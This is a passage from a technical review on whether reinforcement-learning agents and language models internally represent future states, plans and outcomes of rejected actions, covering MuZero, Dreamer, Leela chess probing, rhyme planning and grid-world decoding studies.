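$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average value the search has found after taking action $a$ in the current state, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried that action there, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of tries for all actions in that state. $P_a$ is the action's probability under the policy prior, and $c$ is a weight that grows slowly. The second term favours actions with high prior probability and shrinks as the search tries them. When a simulation reaches an untried action, $g$ computes one new state, $f$ evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari video games, MuZero chooses a move according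 to how often the search tried each one.

Training unrolls the model for five steps, using actions the agent took, and adjusts all three networks to reduce the errors in reward, value and policy. It never compares $s^k$ with the actual state of the game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Suppose the robot with the vase were a MuZero agent. After "right", its model would need a hidden state that gives a reward of −1 and a value of 9. That state could be the same whether the vase was broken or whole, since the vase doesn't affect the points. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gets the values right, even if it is wrong about other parts of the world.

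### Models trained to show the world

Dreamer, another family of agents, learns its policy from rollouts inside its own model. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training, in which the model learns to reconstruct each observation from its hidden state. The training also pulls the state predicted from an action towards the state inferred once the next observation arrives. An observer can therefore use the agent's own decoder to see an imagined state as an image. Two recent variants don't allow this because they match the encoder's summaries of observations instead of reconstructing images, according to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026).

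The Thinker agent (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) has a model that predicts future frames, and it learns for itself how to use that model. Before each real action, it takes 19 steps inside the model and can return to the present state at any point to try something else. In one Sokoban example, the agent tried four plans, each pushing boxes towards targets, and then followed the third for its next five moves. The predicted frames showed these plans before the agent moved.

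MuZero's performance seems to depend little on predicting observations. When *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added a loss for predicting them, the model became more faithful but the agent's performance hardly changed. Strong play is therefore poor evidence that the predicted states depict the world.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The encoder's hidden states largely recovered the grid of positions and velocities, stretched so that states of similar value lay close together. But the states predicted by unrolling the dynamics function moved through a different region from the encodings of the same moments. A probe trained on encoded states might therefore fail on predicted ones even if both contain the same information.

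### Decoding the predicted boards

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents with a decoder that turns hidden states back into observations. They used 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They gave the model the actions from a recorded game, unrolled it for up to 20 steps and compared the decoded observations with the real ones.

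In the board games, the decoded stones were mostly correct after a few steps and blurry after 20. In Atari, the errors grew faster, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. As a control, the researchers also decoded the encoder's state for each later frame, without unrolling. The Breakout decoder couldn't show the ball even from these states, so the ball's absence from a predicted frame doesn't mean that the dynamics function lost information about it.

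A Gomoku board is easier to predict correctly than it looks. The unrolled model receives every move as input, and each move only adds a stone, so the model could succeed by keeping a list of moves. In Go, it would also have to account for captured stones.

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent and applied its loss to the unrolled states, which pushed those states to be decodable. Playing strength stayed roughly the same, so the results are evidence that MuZero can plan with states that depict the board. An ordinary MuZero agent, trained without this pressure, may store much less about the board. Training a probe on a frozen ordinary agent would test that directly.

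Decoding MuZero's search tree showed positions that could never occur in a game. MuZero checks move legality only at the current position, so inside the tree it can place a stone on an occupied point or play on after the game has ended. In one Gomoku tree, White completes five in a row after Black has already won. The decoded board is blurry there, but the predicted value still correctly favours Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

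The search also reduces the effect of errors in value by averaging over many states. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. But the averaging has limits, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

### Accurate mostly for its own policy

A recorded game tests only the actions that the agent took. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the others. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so the researchers could execute any sequence of $h$ actions and compare the rewards with the model's predictions:

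$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Under the agent's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The researchers then ran every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

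No sensible agent would choose most of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested the models on policies from other points in the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. A search with such a model may miss a good plan because the model doesn't predict that the plan is good.

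To test how this affects planning, they replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network with random rollouts in the model. The resulting search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search using the true simulator. With the prior restored, planning did better than following the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

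The prior normally saves time by directing the search toward promising moves. He et al. argue that it also keeps the search on actions for which the model is accurate, because the prior imitates the behaviour that produced the training data. In Cart Pole, early in training, they found that the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions with the prior than when every action had equal probability, and that the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. They measured only errors in reward, so the study doesn't show whether the model also predicted the right states when it predicted the right reward.

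### Imagined states in newer agents

Reconstructing observations doesn't remove this dependence on the agent's own policy. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five agents with visual world models, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and froze the models. The generated games looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions, but balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air when a controller trained separately in real Pong chose them. New policies trained entirely inside the frozen models did badly in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. DIAMOND's score fell from 19.7 to −9.6. The study used one training run per agent, but four of the models also showed this drop in score in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

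A model's predicted states can also be readable by a probe but a poor guide to what an action changes. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, separated these two properties with a three-stage test. The probe first had to read a quantity, such as the speed of a simulated running animal, from encodings of real states. It then had to detect the difference an action made from encodings of the real states five steps later. Vakalis applied the probe to the states the model had predicted for the same actions only if it passed both stages.

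The scores below are $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than predicting that the action has no effect.

| Task and model | Effect read from real later states | Effect read from predicted states |
|---|---|---|
| Running, three LeWorldModel checkpoints | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Running, five PreJEPA models | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Spinning an object, three LeWorldModel runs | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

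All of these models encoded the present speed well enough to pass, but their predictions of how an action would change it ranged from mediocre to badly wrong. In the worst group, the predicted change in the whole hidden state pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part that the probe read as speed pointed in the wrong direction and was about twice the correct size. An overall comparison of hidden states would have missed this error. The probe could be partly at fault, however, because it was trained on real encodings, and de Vries and colleagues found that predicted states in MuZero can be arranged differently.

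*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a navigation agent that predicts its hidden state 0.4 seconds ahead. Decoders recovered free space, depth and the layout of objects more accurately from this predicted state than from standard image features of the real future frame. But most of a scene stays the same for 0.4 seconds, so much of what they recovered may be information about the present.

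### Predicting the next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared agents with and without explicit plans. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast what each agent would do, given the current board, the agent's current action and some of the agent's internal computation.

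| Agent | How it chooses actions | Internal computation given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned model | The most visited line of play in the tree |
| Thinker | Learned use of a learned model | All the plans it tried, with summaries |
| DRC | No world model, but behaves as if planning | Its memory at every tick |
| IMPALA | No world model and no sign of planning | The last convolutional layer |

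The predictor had two tasks. The first was to predict the agent's next five actions, with credit only if all five were right. For the second, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which did not affect the game, and the task was to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Baseline predictors received only the board and the current action.

With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plan raised accuracy on the five actions from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain, and both agents' plans also improved predictions about the blue square. The activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of actions but did not improve predictions about the blue square.

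Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA ignore the blue square because it has no effect on reward. That may be true, but the predictor was also given the board, which shows the square, so it needed only the agent's path from the activations. Bush and colleagues could decode from a DRC agent's memory which squares it would step onto, though their agent had trained ten times longer, so its plans may have been clearer. Chung and colleagues' predictor may also have lost the plan when it compressed the memory at each tick to 128 numbers before combining it with the board. The comparison therefore shows that explicit plans are easier to use than activations, but not how much information the activations contain.

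The MuZero in this study was also unusual because it used Thinker's type of world model, which predicts frames. The researchers added a loss on the whole image so that the model would keep details irrelevant to reward, such as the blue square. Ordinary MuZero training has no such loss to make the model represent the square.

The second prediction method simulates the agent instead of examining its internals. The researchers trained a separate world model, ran the DRC or IMPALA policy in it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. When this model was accurate, the method beat even the explicit plans on both tasks. They then made accurate modelling harder in three ways: by shrinking the model, by cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, and by showing the agent's position with an error of up to one square. These changes generally harmed action predictions from explicit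 plans less than those from simulation. An agent follows its own plan even if the plan is based on a mistake, whereas a policy simulated in a faulty world model meets situations that the real agent never will. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

### Reading a plan before the agent acts

An explicit plan lists the actions in order, with a predicted state for each. It also includes action sequences that the agent considered but didn't choose. With a DRC agent, an observer first has to find the plan with probes.

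The actions in a plan are more reliable than the predicted states. In one sequence predicted by the shrunken model, a box went through a wall and the blue square had disappeared. An observer could use such a plan to predict the agent's moves correctly and still be wrong about their effects. The plan is most likely to omit effects that the model didn't need to represent during training, which for the robot would include the broken vase.

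Predicted states can also look better than the real outcome. Berger and colleagues found that when Dreamer-style models started from unfamiliar states, their predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones while the real environment moved to different states. When the familiar states were successful ones, the models predicted too much reward. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from visual inspection, but it suggests that a clear prediction of success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed in an unusual situation.

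MuZero searches again after every move, so it may not follow the line it currently favours. Some of its look-ahead may also happen outside the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well with a single simulation, when it chose moves from the policy prior alone, and suggested that the prior had internalised the benefits of search. An observer would again have to probe the policy network's activations to learn what outcomes it predicts.

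## Do agents represent what would follow from actions they reject?

MuZero's search tree contains the moves that the agent considered and rejected, with a predicted state for each. Most agents keep no such record, and most of the probes described so far can't supply the missing predictions. Their labels come from the path that the agent took or favoured, so no label shows what would have followed from an action that the agent rejected.

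Let $Y$ be a future event, such as the vase breaking, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy. The on-policy probability of the event in state $s$ is $P^{\pi}(Y \mid s)$. For the counterfactual, someone forces the first action and then lets the agent carry on as usual. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, mark a forced action with the operator $do$, which gives $P^{\pi}(Y \mid s, do(a))$. The two are related as follows:

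$$P^{\pi}(Y \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P^{\pi}(Y \mid s, do(a))$$

If the agent always takes the same action in $s$, that action has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the outcomes of the other actions don't affect the on-policy probability.

Take the robot at its starting square and consider only "right" and "up".

| | "Right" (chosen) | "Up" (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen | Vase breaks, robot reaches the charger in two moves | Vase stays whole, robot reaches the charger in four moves |
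| What the network might contain | "Vase will break", "will reach charger" | A low score |

A probe for whether the vase will break could be right every time on this network. But an overseer could not use it to find out whether the robot had foreseen a harmless alternative, because the network contains no prediction about what would happen to the vase if the robot chose "up".

### Chess positions with two good moves

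Cruz looked for rejected alternatives in the Leela chess network, using positions with two promising lines of three moves each, A and B. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and each reply and follow-up at least 70% once the earlier moves had been played. One of the lines had to be the principal variation, and it could not end in checkmate because the network seems to handle checkmates differently. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that damage to any of those squares could be linked to only one line. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

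Cruz then patched in activations from altered positions where both first moves were still legal but the network rated neither highly. Patching the square where B's first move lands consistently made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. This is expected, because the network scores a move partly from its target square. More interestingly, patching the target square of B's *third* move often had the same effect. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line and varied between types of puzzle. The four types shown contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

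The network could behave like this without comparing the outcomes of the two lines. Its move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Suppose A and B have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If the damage lowers B's score by one unit, B's weight shrinks by a factor of $e$, and A rises to 63% although A's score hasn't changed. The attention head L12H12 is consistent with this explanation. It generally carries information from each line's third move to the same line's first move, and carries little between the lines.

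Cruz's results support the claim that a move's score depends on information about its follow-up, even when another move is equally likely to be played. Two stored patterns, each adding to the score of its own first move, would produce these results. A network that works out where each line leads and picks the better one would also produce them, because it could evaluate the lines separately and compare them only at the output.

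However, both moves in these puzzles are plausible, and neither is clearly rejected. Cruz provides a little evidence on rejected moves. The attention head L12H12 favours the squares of the principal variation even in puzzles where the network prefers another move. In one hand-built position with two ways to force checkmate, the network chose neither, yet the head still attended weakly to the squares of both. In these cases, the network wrongly passed over good moves. Most moves an agent rejects are bad, and the experiment doesn't test whether the network represents why. In Sokoban, too, the competing routes that Taufeeque and colleagues traced were both workable.

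*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to find paths. On short problems that the models solved, their hidden states before the answer carried more information about an unused correct path than about an incorrect decoy. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible explanations for such a signal. The model may have computed the consequences of the alternative, it may only encode how the parts of the problem are connected, or the decoder may have reconstructed the alternative itself. More than one explanation can be true.

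### What an agent's choices reveal

We can also deduce some of what an agent must know from what it can do, without looking at its activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode the transition probabilities of its environment, including the effects of actions it would reject under most goals.

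The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or several sequences joined by "or". Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

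If the agent meets these conditions, its policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for $n > 1$. The error bound shrinks as the agent gets more reliable or handles longer goals. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception in practice, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a small probability.

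The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes environments where a vase can break or a Sokoban box can get stuck in a corner. It therefore doesn't cover irreversible consequences, which are often the ones an overseer most wants to know about.

To see how the recovery works, take a floor with no vase or charger, and put ice on the robot's starting square. "Right" now moves the robot to the middle square with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

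- Open with "right", then try "right" from the icy square four times and succeed at most $k$ times.
- Open with "up", then make the same four attempts and succeed more than $k$ times.

The opening move only commits the robot to one option and doesn't count as an attempt. A perfect agent chooses whichever option is more likely to succeed.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Opening move |
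|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | Up |
| 1 | 8.4% | 91.6% | Up |
| 2 | 34.8% | 65.2% | Up |
| 3 | 76.0% | 24.0% | Right |

The robot switches at $k = 3$, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/4, or 0.75. Each attempt has two subgoals (reaching the icy square and trying "right", then getting the specified result), and the opening move adds one, so the depth is 9. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.23, and the actual error is 0.05.

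An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at $k = 2$, because 34.8% is more than half of 65.2%. The estimate would then be 0.5 and the guarantee would widen to 0.32, though more attempts would narrow it again.

The result fails for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to identify the action most likely to produce the desired state, but doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. It makes the same choice whether its two best actions work 70% and 60% of the time or 7% and 6%. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't infer anything about the size of any transition probability from even a perfect agent of this kind.

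They also tested a simpler recovery procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 200. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the recovery still worked on average. However, each agent had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the test shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

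### Behaviour does not locate the model

Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is true of the activations for all goals and states taken together, but it doesn't follow that the model is present in the activations before a particular choice. In the icy example, the observer combines several answers to recover one probability, and the activations behind each answer might encode only which option is better. A table listing the right first action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

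The theorem also implies little about the chess and Sokoban networks, which each pursue a single goal. An agent that never has to attempt the opposite of its goal may never learn what its rejected actions do, or may never reveal what it has learned about them.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, extend it by requiring less of the agent. They prove that if an imperfect agent decides from the current state and goal alone, its failure rate exceeds any fixed level below 1 once goals are deep enough. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. The test needs the transition's true probability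 for comparison. They also show that where an agent is incompetent, its behaviour can fit an incorrect world model.

In a maze with 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper lay at transitions that had failed. An agent can evidently do well on some tasks while representing little about the rest of its environment. MuZero's errors on policies unlike its own are consistent with this.

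### Choosing needs only the differences

An agent also has a reason to discard much of what it could know about its options. Whatever will happen regardless of its choice can't affect which choice is best. Chen, Wang and Li make this precise. Let $M(s,a)$ record how often each future event is expected to happen after $do(a)$, if the agent then follows a fixed policy, with later events discounted. Subtracting the average over the available actions $A$ leaves the effect of choosing $a$:

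$$K(s,a) = M(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} M(s,b)$$

Suppose the original robot, with its vase and charger, chooses between "right" and "up" while a nearby lamp is about to switch off on a timer. The quantities below assume no discounting and enough steps to reach the charger.

| Event | $M$, "right" | $M$, "up" | $K$, "right" | $K$, "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp switches off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
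| Robot reaches the charger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase breaks | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues prove that $K$ is enough to compare the actions under any bounded reward that depends on these events, and that no coarser summary is enough for all such rewards. An agent with one fixed reward can keep even less information. The robot's points don't depend on the vase, so it needs to represent only that "right" is worth 2 points more than "up".

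Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict these differences directly and compared them with networks of the same size that predicted complete observations. The experiments used four simulated bodies from a standard set of control tasks, and every observation included random activity that the actions couldn't affect. The networks had to pick the best first action for rewards that weren't used in training.

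| Task | Predicts differences | Predicts observations | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 99.98% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| Reacher | 95.5% | 26.0% | 20% |
| Cheetah | 64.1% | 26.9% | 20% |
| Walker | 31.3% | 29.9% | 20% |

The random activity favours the first method by design, and on Walker the advantage nearly disappears. These networks also learned differences because the researchers trained them to. The experiment shows that a network of limited size can choose better by ignoring what its options share, but it isn't evidence that ordinary agents do so. The Sokoban DRC, for example, has a reason not to, because it also outputs an estimate of its total future reward, which has to include rewards it would get whatever it did next.

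By this argument, if a probe can't recover the full state that "up" would lead to, the agent may still have compared "up" with "right" on everything relevant to its choice. A probe trained on the difference between the two outcomes might succeed where a probe for either outcome fails. But the information the agent discards can matter a great deal to an overseer. If every available action led to the same accident, an agent that represented only the differences between outcomes would not represent the accident at all. Chen and colleagues list safety monitoring among the uses that might need the missing information.

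### Testing rejected actions directly

A simulator that can return to a saved state makes a direct experiment possible:

1. Run a trained agent to some state, and save the simulator's state and the agent's activations from just before it chooses.
2. Impose one legal action, let the agent continue under its usual policy for a fixed number of steps, and record the outcome.
3. Restore the saved state, including the agent's memory, and repeat for every other legal action.
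4. Train a probe to predict each outcome from the saved activations and the name of the imposed action.

Chen and colleagues use a similar branching procedure to train their models. They also reuse the same random numbers in every branch, so that chance events aren't mistaken for effects of the action.

The baseline probe would receive the observation and the name of the action. The experimenter would score chosen and rejected actions separately, since an agent that represents only its on-policy future could raise the overall average through the chosen actions alone. The outcome should also lie several steps ahead, because a probe could easily predict where a single push moves a box in Sokoban, but predicting where all four boxes will be twenty moves later is much harder.

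A stricter test would use pairs of levels in which the agent takes the same action with the same result, but an extra wall in one level changes what would have followed from an action it rejects. If the probe on the activations detects that change better than the baseline does, the network has probably computed something about the rejected action. Also training the probe on differences between outcomes would help to detect an agent that keeps only the differences.

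No published study appears to have run this experiment in full. *EVOKE* comes close, but its probe read the language model's activations only after the model received the candidate action.

Some language models write out alternatives unprompted. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), a model solving box puzzles wrote out at least one alternative action in 83.5% of episodes after reinforcement learning, up slightly from 81.8% before. Each alternative was a single action long. An observer can read these alternatives without a probe, but they give no information about actions the model rejected without writing them down.

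## Do language models represent what they are about to write or do?

A language model acts by writing. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, a program picks a token and adds it to the input, and the model runs again. The model's own later text is therefore the closest equivalent to a chess network's future move. That text may include a *tool call*, a command in a fixed format that other software carries out, such as one to search the web or delete a file.

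A model that represents a coming tool call has predicted its own action, but it may not have predicted the action's effects. Its activations could contain "delete this folder" and nothing about what is in the folder or which programs will stop working without it. Most of the research is on ordinary writing, where this distinction hardly exists because the only immediate result of writing "rabbit" is that the text contains the word "rabbit".

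### Later tokens in a single hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could recover from one token's activations at one layer. They copied these activations from a run of the language model GPT-J-6B into a run on an unrelated prompt. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". If the activations on "in" already carry information about "York", the second run should produce "York" after "New". The best version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors. It recovered the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts each token from the one before it.

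The decoder in this experiment was GPT-J itself, and it also received the intervening token ("New"), so it could complete a familiar phrase from a small hint. Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. Accuracy was 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%.

Even if the information is in the activations, the model may not have computed it for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one token only because it will help at a later one. With *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps to predict the next token happens to help later as well. Training can produce pre-caching because later tokens read from earlier ones through attention, so the gradient that adjusts the weights has a term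 for every such pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the expected error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ denotes the weights as used at position $i$. The terms with $j > i$ train the computation at position $i$ to reduce errors at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained a model without those terms, which they call *myopic* training, and measured how much worse it became.

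In an artificial task, the network received a random number at each position and sometimes had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum. Normally trained networks solved it by computing each sine in advance. Myopic networks did little or no better than always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it.

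Ordinary text seems to require much less preparation. A model of GPT-2's size reached an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier tokens reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so this result may not hold for much larger ones.

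Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with an error of 3.29 after myopic training and 2.53 after normal training. Their version of myopic training also stopped later errors from adjusting some of the attention weights that give later tokens access to earlier ones, which may partly explain why the gap was larger. They then trained a linear map on Gemma 2, a larger model, to predict tokens up to five places further on. The map relied less on features that mainly affect later tokens than on features that mainly affect the next one. So a model may prepare for later text, but a probe that decodes future tokens from ordinary prose is probably relying mostly on breadcrumbs, the features that the model computes to predict the next token.

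### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets are a better place to look for preparation, because the first line constrains the last word of the second. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that prompted much of this work, which was done on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The experimenters broke the model's activations into features and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

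Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, so the model had been choosing them to lead to "rabbit". Injecting a feature for "green" could make a line end in "green" even though it didn't rhyme. Across 25 other poems, the model ended the line with an injected word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

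Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this result to define planning as a combination of two effects. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. A model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need a plan to continue, although a probe could probably decode many of its later tokens because they are so predictable. A model may also represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas" without planning, since it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

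In one simple test, models complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", a model has to take account of "accountant" before writing it. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an" where it was needed, and the smallest two always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely, even in medium-sized models that usually got the article wrong. This is backward planning over a distance of two words, since the planned noun affects the article before it. When writing couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

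Maar and colleagues are more optimistic that models represent what they are about to write. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on rhyming couplets, steering a single token at the end of the first line. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between lines ending in two different sounds. Steered models generally rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. Steering often changed the middle of the second line as well. For example, Gemma 2 9B replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line. Every model restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance.

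But for most of these models, the best place to steer was the last word of the first line. That is the word the model has to rhyme with, so the steering may have changed the model's representation of its input rather than a plan for its output. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at that last word or at the line break after it.

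| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Changes the rhyme until about layer 30 | Changes the rhyme in up to 63% of samples |
| Qwen3-32B | Changes the rhyme in every layer | Almost no effect |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Changes the rhyme in every layer | Almost no effect |

Linear probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in all three models. Qwen and Llama apparently don't use the information at that position, and instead attend to the rhyme word when they need it. In Gemma, five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. The 63% figure for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

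Even in Gemma, the patches changed the sound of the rhyme, and the model could represent that sound ("end in *-ight*") without having chosen a specific word such as "night". This might also reconcile Maar and colleagues' results with Hanna and Ameisen's, since a required sound could influence the middle of a line before the model chooses a word. The evidence that a model chooses a specific word in advance comes mainly from Claude.

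Ma and Rui also ran their probes on ordinary text. There, the probes predicted eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies, though that is about the distance from the line break to the rhyme in couplets. How far ahead a model represents its output seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that in models trained on text generated from a grammar, the computation before the first output token is informative mainly about the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it is informative much further ahead.

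### Properties of a whole response

A model could settle general features of an answer without choosing any of its words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small nonlinear probes on the activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. Separate probes predicted the length of the response, the number of steps in a maths solution, which animal a story would introduce, which multiple-choice option the model would choose after explaining itself, and whether its answer would be correct. On eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes did better than chance at all of these, and they still did, less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset.

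The models always wrote their most probable next token, so the prompt determined the whole response. This makes the recomputation problem as severe as it can be. A person who read only the prompts could guess that a question about why oceans matter would get a longer answer than a request for a capital city. The classification results compare the probes with random guessing, a much weaker baseline than a probe trained on the text of the prompt.

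The story animals are harder to explain this way, because an opening sentence about a car doesn't obviously lead to a parrot. Probes for the animal were accurate at the start of the response, less accurate in the middle and more accurate again just before the model named it. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first forms an overall plan and then concentrates on individual words. But they trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so accuracy may have dropped because the probes worked less well on activations from the middle of a sentence. Dong and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they leave open whether the decoded properties influence the response. Hanna and Ameisen argue that successful probing does not establish that a model is planning.

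### Ten moves in a grid world

The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues is closer to the experiments on games, because GPT-OSS-20B had to act in a world with a known state. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and had to choose the next move on the shortest route to the goal. It reasoned briefly in writing before each move and received the updated grid afterward. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

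The researchers took activations from three tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it, and trained decoders to predict the next ten moves the model made. A decoder got credit for a sequence only if every move in it was right. These scores are from the best decoder.

| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
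| 5 | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | Lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Lower | 0.006% |

The decoder did better on sequences of up to four moves when it used activations from after the reasoning, but on longer sequences it did better with activations from before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the overall route to the immediate move. However, the reversal is based on few cases, since 7.3% of a 300-run test set is at most 22 runs. Some information about the route also became easier to decode after the reasoning, when the average error of a probe for the distance to the goal fell from 3.2 to 2.7 steps.

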